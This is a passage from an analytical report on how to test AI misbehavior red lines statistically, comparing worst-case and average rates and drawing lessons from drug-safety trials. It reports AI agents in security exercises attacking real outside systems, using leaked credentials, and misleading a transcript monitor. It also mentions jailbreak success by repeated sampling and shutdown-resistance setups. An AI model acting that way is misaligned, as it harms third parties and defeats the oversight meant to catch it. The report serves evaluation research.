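Angell and colleagues estimated F on 30% of the paraphrased queries, and the predictions closely matched the results on the other 70%. This was an easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of nearly every request on both sides. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the data. If no tested query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the predicted chance of exceeding it is zero, even for a billion new queries. Jones and colleagues' line can extend beyond the highest tested rate, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining it with their more accurate estimates.

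Their method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot use it on a model available only through a company's servers. They tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to conversations, but the correction then multiplies probability ratios across every turn. Small differences between the two versions could compound over a long agent task and make the estimate much less stable.

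### A real tail or a noisy one

The highest measured rate normally rises as a team tests more configurations, even if none is worse than the rest. To find out why it rose, the team can retest the configuration with the highest measured rate at each search size. The table compares world A, where every configuration has a true rate of 2%, with the earlier set of 1,000 configurations, where 990 have a rate of 1%, nine have 10% and one has 60%. Each search uses 50 runs per configuration, and the figures are averages over many searches.

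| Configurations tested | World A: reported maximum | World A: fresh retest | Real tail: reported maximum | Real tail: fresh retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4% | 2% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 2% | 14% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10.8% | 2% | 60% | 60% |

The reported maximum rises in both cases, and with ten configurations it is higher in world A. Only the retests show the difference, because their rates stay at 2% in world A and climb steeply where some configurations really are worse.

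Another check is to run each configuration more times. In world A, the reported maximum then falls toward 2%, while a maximum that comes from a real tail settles at the true rate of the worst configuration tested.

This check should come before any forecast. Suppose a team in world A fits Jones and colleagues' line to rates measured from 50 runs per configuration. About 0.3% of configurations will have a measured rate of at least 10%, and about 0.05% will reach 12%. Extending a line through these points gives a forecast highest rate of roughly 17% among 100,000 configurations, although none of them has a true rate above 2%, because the line was fitted to the tail of the noise. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by reading probabilities directly from the model. A tester who can't do that should use enough runs to make the noise small compared with the differences between the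 top configurations, and check that the ranking holds up in a retest.

### Why an adaptive search does not support a forecast

Both forecasts assume that the tested configurations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that future ones will come from the same distribution. But attackers adapt, and Jones and colleagues point out that users may also use models in new settings. A sample of ordinary use collected before such a change provides little information about the tail of the distribution afterward.

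An adaptive search breaks the assumption during the test itself. Suppose an automated red-teaming program tries 100 prompts, then tests 900 variations of the one with the highest misbehavior rate. The ten highest rates will probably all come from near-copies of a single prompt. The top 1% of these 1,000 tests does not correspond to the top 1% of prompts that users or attackers will send. A line fitted to the ten rates would mainly reflect how quickly the program was improving its prompt, and that pace may not continue.

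A team can use the adaptive search to find a bad configuration, then retest it to get a lower limit on the worst-case rate. The team can also draw a separate random sample of configurations to forecast the highest rate likely to arise in a given amount of ordinary use.

If the team is concerned about attackers who search adaptively, it can instead treat each complete search as one draw. It would run the same program 100 times from independent starting points, with the same budget, and retest the configuration that each search returns. Those 100 rates come from a fixed distribution. Their average estimates the search-procedure rate, and the team could use the highest ten to forecast the highest rate among 1,000 or 10,000 such searches. The forecast would apply to attackers who use that program with that budget, but an attacker with a better method could still find a configuration with a higher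 rate.

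## Proving that a line is crossed and proving that it is not

An estimate of the worst-case rate alone doesn't settle whether a model complies with a 5% limit. To prove a violation, a critic only has to show that one reachable configuration has a true rate above 5%, while a developer proving compliance has to show that every reachable configuration is below 5%. The number of configurations tested affects these two proofs differently. In the examples below, each proof may be wrong at most 5% of the time.

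### How many bad runs prove a crossing

Suppose the critic picks one configuration before testing and runs it 50 times. If its true rate were exactly 5%, there would be a 10.4% chance of five or more bad runs and a 3.8% chance of six or more. Six bad runs are therefore enough to prove a crossing.

If the critic instead tests 200 configurations and reports the highest count of bad runs, a count of six doesn't prove that the line is crossed. A model with a true rate of 5% in every configuration would produce at least one count of six or more in over 99.9% of such searches. It would produce a count of nine or more in 14% of searches and ten or more in 3%, so the critic needs at least ten bad runs in one configuration.

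The team's 8 bad runs in 50 would therefore prove a crossing only if it had chosen that configuration in advance.

In a fresh retest, six bad runs in 50 would again be enough. The lower threshold makes moderate violations easier to prove. A configuration with a true rate of 15% has a 78% chance of producing at least six bad runs in 50, but only a 21% chance of producing at least ten.

### How many clean runs prove compliance

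Fifty-nine clean runs are enough to show that a configuration complies, but 50 are not. A configuration with a true rate of 5% produces 50 clean runs 7.7% of the time, which is more than the allowed error. With 59 runs, the chance falls to 4.8%, which is within the allowed error.

The developer does not need to correct for the number of configurations. If one of the 200 has a true rate of 5% or more, the developer can wrongly declare compliance only if that configuration passes its own test, which happens at most 4.8% of the time. Requiring the other 199 to pass as well can only make the mistake less likely.

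| Configurations tested | Bad runs in 50 that prove a crossing | Clean runs per configuration that prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 59 |
| 10 | 8 | 59 |
| 200 | 10 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 59 |

The guarantee holds only if the developer counts every configuration it tests and gives each one a single attempt. If it retests configurations that fail, one with a true misbehavior rate of 5% has a 39% chance of passing within ten attempts.

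The test is also very hard to pass. A model with a true rate of 0.1% under all 200 configurations would average about 12 bad runs in 11,800, and its chance of having none would be less than one in 100,000. The developer can allow some bad runs if it does more runs per configuration. For example, it can allow one bad run in 93 or two in 124 without raising the error above 5%. If it allows up to 12 in 386, a model with a true rate of 1% under every configuration would pass all 200 tests more than 95% of the time. That takes 77,200 runs, nearly eight times as many as the team's original search.

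Even then, the developer has proved nothing about any configuration it did not test. If it drew the 200 configurations at random from actual use and every test gave the right answer, it could be 95% confident that configurations above the limit make up no more than about 1.5% of use. This result bounds a high quantile of the misbehavior rate, but the worst-case rate remains unknown.

Many results, including the team's 8 bad runs, will prove neither that the line is crossed nor that it is not. What should happen to the model then depends on which side has the burden of proof, which is a policy choice.

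### Union-intersection and intersection-union tests

Statisticians name these two structures based on the null hypothesis, the claim a test tries to disprove. The critic uses a union-intersection test, in which the null hypothesis is that every configuration complies, and any one exception disproves it.

The developer's null hypothesis is that at least one configuration is over the limit. To reject it, the developer must show that every configuration is within the limit, using an intersection-union test.

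Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*, debate the intersection-union test as regulators apply it to copies of existing drugs. A copy must not deliver much more or much less of the drug than the original. The null hypothesis is that it does one or the other, and the manufacturer must rule out both. Berger explains that if each of the two tests has an error rate of 5%, the combined test's error rate is at most 5%. But in a union-intersection test, the individual tests need a stricter standard to keep the combined error rate at 5%.

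A copy cannot deliver both too much and too little, so the two parts of the null hypothesis cannot both be true. In the comments, the philosopher Deborah Mayo asked whether the guarantee still holds when several parts can be true together, as when a job candidate may be weak in both philosophy and statistics. She concluded that it does. The parts can also be true together for AI, where 150 of the 200 configurations might be over the limit at once.

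Berger also notes that the standard test can be so cautious that, for a copy at the edge of the permitted range, the chance of approval falls toward zero as the measurements get noisier. Berger and a colleague designed tests with the same error rate that approve acceptable copies more often, but these can approve a copy whose measured difference lies outside the permitted range. Senn considers that unacceptable in practice. A red-line test built the same way could certify a configuration whose measured misbehavior rate was above 5%, which would be equally hard to defend.

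### Choosing which configuration to run next

The counts so far assume the same number of runs for every configuration. A tester can often decide with fewer runs by using each result to choose which configuration to run next. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, study how to do this when testing whether the lowest average in a fixed list of options is above or below a threshold. The same mathematics applies to the highest average, so the options can be configurations and the averages their misbehavior rates.

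They prove a minimum for the average number of runs that any reliable method needs. It depends on how easily data can distinguish a rate p from the limit L:

d(p, L) = p × ln(p/L) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − L))

With a 5% chance of error, the minimums are:

to prove a crossing: 2.65 / d(worst-case rate, L)

to prove compliance: the sum of 2.65 / d(p(c), L) over all configurations

In world B, where one configuration has a true rate of 30% and the other 199 have 2%, proving that a 5% limit is crossed takes at least about 8 runs. In world A, where all 200 have a true rate of 2%, proving compliance takes at least about 218 runs per configuration, or about 44,000 in total. A configuration with a rate of 4%, just below the limit, would need about 2,350 runs on its own.

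The 8 runs would be enough only if the tester already knew which configuration was bad. Kaufmann and colleagues also prove that, when the allowed error is small enough, any method that treats the configurations alike must run each of them some number of times, even if one is far over the limit.

The best way to allocate runs depends on the answer, which the tester does not know. If one configuration is over the limit, nearly all the runs should go to the worst one. If none is, the runs should be spread over all of them, with more for those closest to the limit. Kaufmann and colleagues' solution is called Murphy Sampling, after Murphy's law. For misbehavior rates, it would repeat three steps:

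1. Use the results so far to work out which true rates are plausible for each configuration.
2. Draw one plausible set of rates at random, but only from the sets in which at least one configuration is over the limit.
3. Run the configuration that has the highest rate in that set.

The method always assumes that some configuration is over the limit, but it provably approaches the best allocation of runs whether or not that is true. If no configuration is over the limit, the assumption leads the method to keep assigning runs to whichever one has the weakest evidence of being under it.

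Their stopping rule has the same asymmetry as the table above. In its simplest form, declaring a violation requires the evidence that one configuration is over the limit to pass a threshold that grows with the number of configurations. Declaring compliance requires the evidence that each configuration is within the limit to pass a lower threshold that does not depend on that number.

A tester can also pool results from several configurations. Suppose they select 20 configurations in advance and each produces 4 bad runs in 50. No single result is convincing, but together they make 80 bad runs in 1,000. That would be very unlikely if all 20 had true rates of 5% or less, so the tester can conclude that at least one is over the limit, but not which one. If the tester picks the 20 after seeing the results, the evidence has to meet a higher threshold to allow for all the groups the tester could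 have picked.

In simulations with ten options, some of them beyond the threshold, Murphy Sampling needed fewer samples than a rival method that always tests the option with the lowest plausible value. With five options that all complied, the two methods did about equally well, and a standard method without the pessimistic assumption did far worse. None of the tests reached a wrong verdict, which Kaufmann and colleagues take as a sign that their thresholds are stricter than necessary.

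### The model's claim and the auditor's claim

Murphy Sampling needs a list of configurations that stays fixed during the test. A red team usually has no such list, because it writes new prompts in response to what it has just seen, and often stops when it runs out of time or finds something alarming. Zhou and colleagues designed their method for this kind of audit. It tests two hypotheses at the same time:

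- **The model's null** is that there is no failure mode, meaning that every group of queries making up at least a share ε of use scores at or above a required average.
- **The auditor's null** is that, within a budget of m tests, the auditor's search will settle on groups that score below the required average.

If a good run scores 1 and a bad run scores 0, a 5% limit on misbehavior means the average score must be at least 0.95. Rejecting the model's null shows that some group is over the limit. Rejecting the auditor's null shows that the model has passed this particular audit. At most one of these nulls can be true, because if the auditor settles on a failing group, then some group is over the limit. At most one can therefore be wrongly rejected, so the tester does not have to correct for running two tests.

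Without the minimum share ε, a single prompt that nobody has yet typed could count as a failure mode, and no audit could rule out that such a prompt exists.

### Testing by betting

Zhou and colleagues measure the evidence by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose an auditor starts with $1 and bets that a configuration exceeds a 5% limit on bad runs. Each bad run multiplies the money by 4, and each good run multiplies it by about 0.84. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 is about 1. If the true rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average.

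In a fair or unfavorable game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore declare a crossing with at most a 5% chance of error. This holds however the auditor chooses each test and decides when to stop, as long as each bet is placed before its result is known. Three bad runs among the first nine would be enough. An auditor who looked only after 50 runs would need eight bad runs, two more than the ordinary test requires.

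The bets also account for the search, because the auditor loses money on exploratory runs that turn up nothing. An auditor who bets everything while testing well-behaved configurations will have almost nothing left when a bad one turns up. The auditor can avoid this by dividing the dollar equally among 200 configurations in advance. Each stake is then half a cent and has to grow 4,000-fold to reach $20 by itself, which takes 11 bad runs in 50. The ordinary test for the highest of 200 requires ten bad runs, but it does not let the auditor check the total after every run and stop early.

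Zhou and colleagues' best method adjusts the odds to the failure rate seen so far and divides the stake among many possible starting times, so that losses while the auditor is still learning do not ruin later bets.

### When passing an audit supports a wider claim

The auditor can report a failure mode at any time, but generally has to use the full budget of m tests before passing a model. Zhou and colleagues prove that even if a model deserves to pass, the probability that a valid method passes it before all m tests are used is at most the allowed error rate. Until then, the results look the same whether the auditor is about to find a failure mode or never will.

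A pass shows only that this auditor did not settle on a failing group. Concluding that no failing group exists requires a consistent strategy, one that will eventually settle on groups below the required average if the model has a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a consistent strategy and a budget that grows without limit, the model passes exactly when it has no failure mode. A strategy that samples queries at random and uses the results to predict where the model fails can be consistent. But the search may take far longer than any real audit, and nobody can guarantee that a group of human red-teamers follows a consistent strategy.

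Their experiments show that a pass from a weak auditor can be misleading. They used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a model that did badly in chemistry. Auditors that fixed their strategy in advance often passed the flawed model because they asked too few chemistry questions. An adaptive auditor, which kept updating its estimate of where the model failed, detected the problem much more often. An auditor given the weak area at the start needed only about 15 to 25 questions. When the simulated model had no failure mode, no method reported one, and the better auditors needed more questions to pass it.

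They also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Eleven of the 28 categories fell below the required average of 83%. The adaptive auditor had no access to the categories' accuracy at the start, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones, and the best betting method again detected failure most often.

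These experiments measured accuracy and used a minimum share of 5%, which is much too large for rare misbehavior. Red teams also tend to write their own test cases. Zhou and colleagues warn that a failure may then concern a group smaller than the minimum share, and that a pass applies only to the auditor's assumptions about how people use the system.

### The thorough QT study

Drug regulators have used a worst-case limit with an intersection-union test for two decades. Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which lengthens the QT interval on an electrocardiogram and can lead to a dangerous irregular heartbeat. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a guideline for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, contains the rules for testing new drugs for this effect.

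The guideline calls for a dedicated trial, the thorough QT study. A drug's effect changes over the hours after a dose, so the trial compares the drug with a placebo at several time points and uses the largest average effect. The drug passes if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that effect is below 10 milliseconds (ms). This limit is meant to give reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 ms, since drugs with effects that small do not appear to cause the irregular heartbeat.

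One such trial tested midostaurin, a leukemia drug, in healthy volunteers. del Corral, Dutreix and colleagues (2012), in *Midostaurin does not prolong cardiac repolarization defined in a thorough electrocardiogram trial*, measured the effect at nine time points over 24 hours. Their hypotheses were:

- **Null:** midostaurin lengthens the interval by 10 ms or more at one or more of the nine time points.
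- **Alternative:** it lengthens the interval by less than 10 ms at all nine.

The largest average effect was 0.7 ms, and the highest upper limit at any time point was 4.7 ms. Midostaurin passed, and the trial needed no correction for testing nine time points.

The same trial contained a test with the opposite structure. To check that they could detect a lengthened interval, del Corral and colleagues gave some volunteers moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that lengthens it. They needed to show an effect above 5 ms at only one of five time points, so this test did need a correction. One hour after the dose, the average effect was 10.7 ms, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.015. The correction raised the p-value to 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

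The trial therefore failed its planned check. Del Corral and colleagues argued that it was sensitive enough anyway, because the effect rose clearly with the concentration of the antibiotic in the blood, as in earlier studies. That is reasonable evidence, but weaker than passing the planned check. A red-line test needs a similar check, such as running it on a model known to misbehave, because finding no misbehavior means little if the test could not have detected it.

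The trial also did not test the effects of midostaurin once a long-lasting by-product, which the body makes from the drug, has fully built up. That takes three to four weeks, and the volunteers took the drug for only three days. For this reason, del Corral and colleagues recommended continued heart monitoring in later trials.

### From many time points to one curve

The nine-part test can fail a harmless drug because of random error at a single time point. The midostaurin results imply a standard error of about 2.4 ms. With that much noise, a drug with a true effect of 3 ms, which the guideline treats as harmless, would pass at a given time point about 90% of the time. If the errors at the nine time points were independent, it would pass at all nine only 38% of the time. Errors in measurements from the same people tend to be correlated, so the real figure is probably between 38% and 90%.

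Health Canada's *Guide for the Analysis and Review of QT/QTc Interval Data* (2010) warns that a false spike at one time point can mislead if the effect is otherwise flat and unrelated to the drug's concentration. It also notes that choosing extreme values biases the result upward, and that the largest effect depends on which time points the trial includes.

Since 2015, the international guidance has allowed companies, under certain conditions, to base the main analysis on the drug's concentration in the blood instead. They fit one model of how the effect changes with concentration and check the upper limit at the highest relevant concentration. All the measurements then contribute to a single test, so noise at one time point affects the result much less.

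*No Evidence of QTc Interval Prolongation With Baxdrostat Treatment* (Sunnåker, Källgren and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test a blood pressure drug in only 28 volunteers. It needed so few partly because every volunteer received each treatment in turn. Patients in current trials take at most 2 mg a day, but the volunteers took single doses of 16 and 32 mg. At the typical peak concentration after 32 mg, the upper limit for the effect was 2.2 ms, far below 10 ms. The positive control, again moxifloxacin, passed its test this time.

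The smaller trial depends on assumptions about the curve. Sunnåker and colleagues checked that the effect changed linearly with concentration, that it did not lag behind the concentration, and that the drug did not change heart rate enough to distort the measurements. A lag, for example, could have made the model's estimate too low.

### Where the comparison with drug testing fails

The thorough QT study shows that a regulator can apply a worst-case limit in practice, but applying one to a language model is much harder. The trial uses a short list of time points fixed in advance. The drug's concentration usually rises and falls smoothly, so measurements at two and three hours also give some information about the time between them. A language model has too many configurations to list, and testing two prompts may reveal nothing about a third, even if the third only rewords one of them.

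AI testers also have no obvious counterpart to concentration. They can raise the temperature, but in the insider trading scenario this did not move every model's misbehavior rate in the same direction. Wording does not lie on any scale. A tester could put a model under more pressure than users are likely to apply, much as the volunteers took 16 times the patients' dose. But the tester would first have to show that misbehavior rises steadily with pressure. Otherwise, finding no misbehavior at high pressure would not rule out a higher rate at moderate pressure.

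The QT limit is also a worst case only over time, because the trial averages over volunteers at each time point. Health Canada cautions that these trials are not large enough to detect unusual individuals. No one searches for the person or the hour at which a drug will do the most harm, whereas attackers search for the prompts that make a model behave worst.

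## Whether a red line should refer to the worst case

Attackers are the most obvious reason for a red line to limit the worst-case rate instead of the average. The full argument has three premises:

- Someone or something will bring the bad configuration about.
- One occurrence can do enough harm to matter.
- The developer can't reliably keep the configuration out of use.

If all three hold, a low average rate is not very reassuring, but much of the argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, a developer that can reliably block a configuration removes it from the reachable set, so the model's behavior there no longer matters.

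### Whether the bad configuration comes about

Attackers do try to misuse AI models. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further attempts to misuse Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include scams, surveillance and biological misuse.

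The four incidents in Anthropic's security exercises show that a bad configuration can also arise by accident. All of them happened in test environments built by the same outside company, and nobody had written a prompt to make the models attack outsiders. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because their names were nearly identical, then downloaded user data and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration kept the exercise running, and the model later broke into someone else's system.

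*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a similar case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute traced 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This case involved no misconfiguration, since the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. They had not told the agents to stay off the open internet, and the tasks were nearly impossible.

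This evidence is limited because all these models were running without their usual safeguards. Accidents are also closer to random draws than to a search for the worst configuration, so they alone support a limit on a high quantile, or on the worst configuration that comes up in a given amount of use. The case for limiting the maximum itself depends mainly on attackers, who can search for the worst configuration.

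### Whether one occurrence is grave enough

The 2026 incidents did less damage than they might have. Anthropic believes that the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. But one of those systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. Muncaster reports no known real-world harm from the UK incident.

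How much one occurrence matters depends on the misbehavior. A chief executive may well get the news some other way if an assistant hides one message from her, but nobody can take back working instructions for a chemical weapon once a model has given them to someone.

Severity is also a reason to set a lower limit, whichever rate the red line refers to. A 5% limit is far too high for something that must not happen even once, because an attacker can keep trying.

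### Whether the developer can keep it out of use

Anthropic later checked three of the four incidents against the safeguards it had switched off. The filters that block hacking requests in its released products would have stopped all three. A separate filter that blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent would have stopped two. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. A developer with evidence like this can reasonably argue for excluding the blocked configurations from the reachable set.

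Some barriers were weaker. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept describing the internet as a simulation and the monitor also treated this as true. Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with an added reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

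The larger difficulty is that a developer can only block configurations it knows about. Anthropic's first review of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January 2026, which the company did not find until August. An earlier edition of METR's comparison quotes a rule from Anthropic's policy at the time that required the company to document that its safeguards would hold even in a partner's environment. But the rule covered deployed models, and these incidents happened during testing. Anthropic now says Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail. That is close to the reasoning behind a worst-case line, although the company does not propose a numerical limit.

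### The analogy with capability testing

Developers already look for extremes when they test what a model can do. According to METR, seven of the twelve published safety policies include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. Testers give the model better tools and prompts, and may train it to stop refusing. Amazon uses the term "maximal capability evaluations", and OpenAI treats the result of any single effort as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

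In misbehavior tests, as in capability tests, a cursory search makes the model look safer than it is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore calls for state-of-the-art elicitation of propensities as well as capabilities. It also lets developers use propensities when defining risk levels. Neither passage specifies whether the highest misbehavior rate or the average should count.

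The analogy with abilities doesn't settle whether a red line should refer to the worst case, because best performance is part of what we mean by an ability. Someone who has lifted 150 kilograms is able to do it, however many attempts failed. A tendency isn't defined by the most extreme behavior anyone has provoked, so a limit on the highest rate needs its own justification. Luck is also a bigger problem for rates than for abilities, since a model seldom writes a working cyberattack by chance.

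Some elicitation methods would remove some of the behavior that a propensity test is meant to measure. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities using versions of its models that almost never refuse. This makes sense for finding out what a model could help an attacker do. But refusing is part of the behavior that a propensity red line covers, and training it away would produce a high misbehavior rate that is weak evidence of how the released model behaves.

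The practice of matching the search to a realistic threat does carry over. Microsoft's policy, for example, bases elicitation effort on the resources available to the relevant attackers. A worst-case red line can likewise base its definition of the reachable set on a realistic threat.

### Crafted inputs and dispositions

Järviniemi and colleagues explain why a result from a deliberate search may be weak evidence of a model's disposition. If researchers build a setup in which a model resists being shut down, the model may have a general tendency to preserve itself. Or the setup may exploit the model's weak resistance to crafted inputs, in which case the same effort could have produced almost any behavior.

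Whether someone had to craft a prompt to cause the misbehavior matters less for a red line meant to stop attackers than for one meant to prevent accidents. A cyberattack harms its victim just as much if the attacker had to craft the prompt, but accidents happen without anyone trying to cause them. The rate of about 80% for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, for example, came from runs in which an automated auditor was trying to draw out misbehavior. Anthropic thinks a fixed environment would probably have given a lower rate. In all the harmful runs, the models had also correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way.

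Running the same search on other models is a useful check. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the value of a search depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A success then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and a failure divides them by nine. If the search succeeds against 90% of both, neither result changes the odds.

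Models did differ in Anthropic's simulated security exercise, where Claude Sonnet 5 took a severely harmful action in 12% of runs, compared with 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the ranking changed when Anthropic gave its models ordinary coding tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking out of their confinement. Mythos 5.1 never tried to get out, while Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs. A single search is therefore weak evidence that one model has a worse disposition than another.

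### The case for an average-rate line

The best argument for limiting the average is that it tracks the amount of harm a model does:

expected number of bad runs = number of runs × average rate

Suppose model A misbehaves in 60% of runs under a configuration that comes up once in a million runs, and never otherwise. Model B misbehaves in 4% of runs under every configuration. At a billion runs a day, model A produces about 600 bad runs and model B produces 40 million. If the harm per bad run is the same, model B is far worse. Yet a red line at a 5% worst-case misbehavior rate forbids model A and allows model B, and a better search for the worst configuration would not change that.

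A limit on the average also encourages developers to fix the problems that people encounter most. Testers can compare their forecasts with what happens after release, as Williams and colleagues did. Tests for common misbehavior can be short, since about 300 clean runs are enough to rule out a rate above 1%. Kaur notes that AdvBench, an established set of harmful prompts, has 520.

Nobody can turn a worst-case rate into expected harm without knowing how often the worst-case configuration occurs. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulation occur.

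The weakness of an average is that it depends on how people use the model. If attackers learn about model A's bad configuration and raise its share of use from one in a million to one in a thousand, the number of bad runs rises from 600 a day to 600,000, even though the model hasn't changed. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that testing before approval cannot by itself limit the harm from an adversary who waits until after approval to interfere with a system's inputs.

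Even without attackers, the average depends on which runs count as use, so a developer that can choose which runs to include in the total can make almost any average look small. Anthropic's incidents come to about 1.5 runs per 100 million in its widest search, but the first three alone come to about 4 per 100,000 in its narrower first review. In the UK institute's test, the rate was 8%.

A fixed set of tests may also contain none of the conditions that cause misbehavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 variants of the blackmail scenario and similar ones from *Agentic Misalignment*, with 20 runs each, and the model never took the misaligned action. The same model took severely harmful actions in 12% of runs in Anthropic's simulation.

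For very rare harms, fixed tests become impractical. Suppose one model causes harm in 14 runs per million and another in half as many. By Kaur's calculation, 100,000 clean runs would only halve the odds that a tester has the more harmful model. A search that separates safe models from unsafe ones can provide much more evidence per test. In the example with success rates of 90% and 10%, one failed search provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts do when distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. Those success rates are illustrative, and a tester would have to establish them for a real search.

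### The incentive to search less

If developers do their own searching, a worst-case line can put careful developers at a disadvantage, because testing more configurations finds more real violations even when fresh retests remove the noise. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 configurations exceed a 5% limit. A developer that tests ten at random has about a 10% chance of finding a violation, while one that tests 100 has about a 65% chance and so is more likely to have to hold back the same model.

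Even where no red line exists, disclosure creates a similar incentive not to look for incidents, because a lab that doesn't look has nothing to disclose. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing its own transcripts, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other AI labs to do the same.

One remedy is to fix the search method, the number of configurations and the number of runs, so that no developer can improve its result by stopping early. But the red line then limits the misbehavior rate that this search finds, which may be far below the worst case, and developers can train their models to withstand a search they know in advance.

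Another remedy is to have someone independent do the search, since they have less to lose from a bad result. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The prospect of outside scrutiny has already had an effect, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. But METR is investigating after the event and needs the company's consent, and a developer that dislikes an outsider's findings could offer less access next time. The passage METR quotes from California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any.

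The two remedies work better together. A developer could first search privately for misbehavior and fix what it finds. An independent tester would then run a search of a set minimum size, using configurations the developer has not seen. Searching hard in private would improve the developer's chance of passing. The tester would need to vary the configurations enough to catch a developer that had fixed the misbehavior only on the exact prompts it found.

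### Comparing models after unequal searches

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often treat different quantities as the same. In one example, researchers reported that a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. Generation Exploitation generated 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and kept the most promising one, while the rival method generated only one. A request that works only 1% of the time will almost always succeed at least once in 392 tries.

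Simply repeating a harmful request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, although that study used a different judge.

Ranking models by their highest reported misbehavior rates is unreliable for the same reason, unless the searches were alike. A worst-case red line doesn't need a ranking, because it compares each model with a fixed limit. If a configuration stays convincingly above 5% in a retest, the model is over the limit, however long the search took. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly exempt red-teaming from their criticism when it serves as an "existence proof". But the evidence from a pass still depends on how extensive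 the search was, because finding no violation in 20 configurations is much weaker evidence than finding none in 20,000.

Giving every model the same search budget helps, but the search may still suit some models better than others, and the judge may make different errors on different models. In another example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The average measured success rate is nevertheless 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more successes on the second.

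### Combining the two limits

A red line can limit both the average rate and the worst-case rate. With an average limit of 0.01% and a worst-case limit of 5%, model A fails the worst-case limit and model B fails the average limit. The average limit only adds a constraint if it is lower than the worst-case limit, because a model that never exceeds 5% under any configuration can't average more than 5%.

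Worst-case and average scores sometimes follow a similar trend. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) scored a fine-tuned model's responses for misalignment in two ways. Taking the worst of three responses to each query gave an average score of 70.7, and averaging all three gave 55.2. Both scores rose as the fine-tuning was allowed to change the model more. But this comparison covers repeated responses to the same queries, and the choice between a worst-case limit and an average limit matters most when a rare configuration behaves very differently from the rest.

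Pairing doesn't settle whether a red line should forbid model A. That depends on the harm:

| Kind of harm | Example | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Common, minor and easy to correct | Flattering users | Average rate |
| Serious, and mostly accidental | An agent deleting a customer's records | Average rate, plus a high quantile or the worst rate at a minimum share of use |
| Grave or irreversible, and useful to attackers | Help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon | Worst-case rate over everything a specified attacker could reach, plus a much lower average rate |

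For some grave harms, even the lowest rate that testers can measure may be too high. Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger sets of test prompts. For a worst-case red line, these could include evidence that an attacker can't get past the safeguards around the model.

The assistant that hides messages from a chief executive belongs in the middle row. One hidden message is rarely a disaster, and outsiders usually have little to gain from causing the assistant to hide one. But if the assistant behaves well on average yet hides messages in 60% of runs at companies with a particular email system, an average over all customers could conceal a problem those companies face every day.

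## How a red-line criterion should state what it refers to

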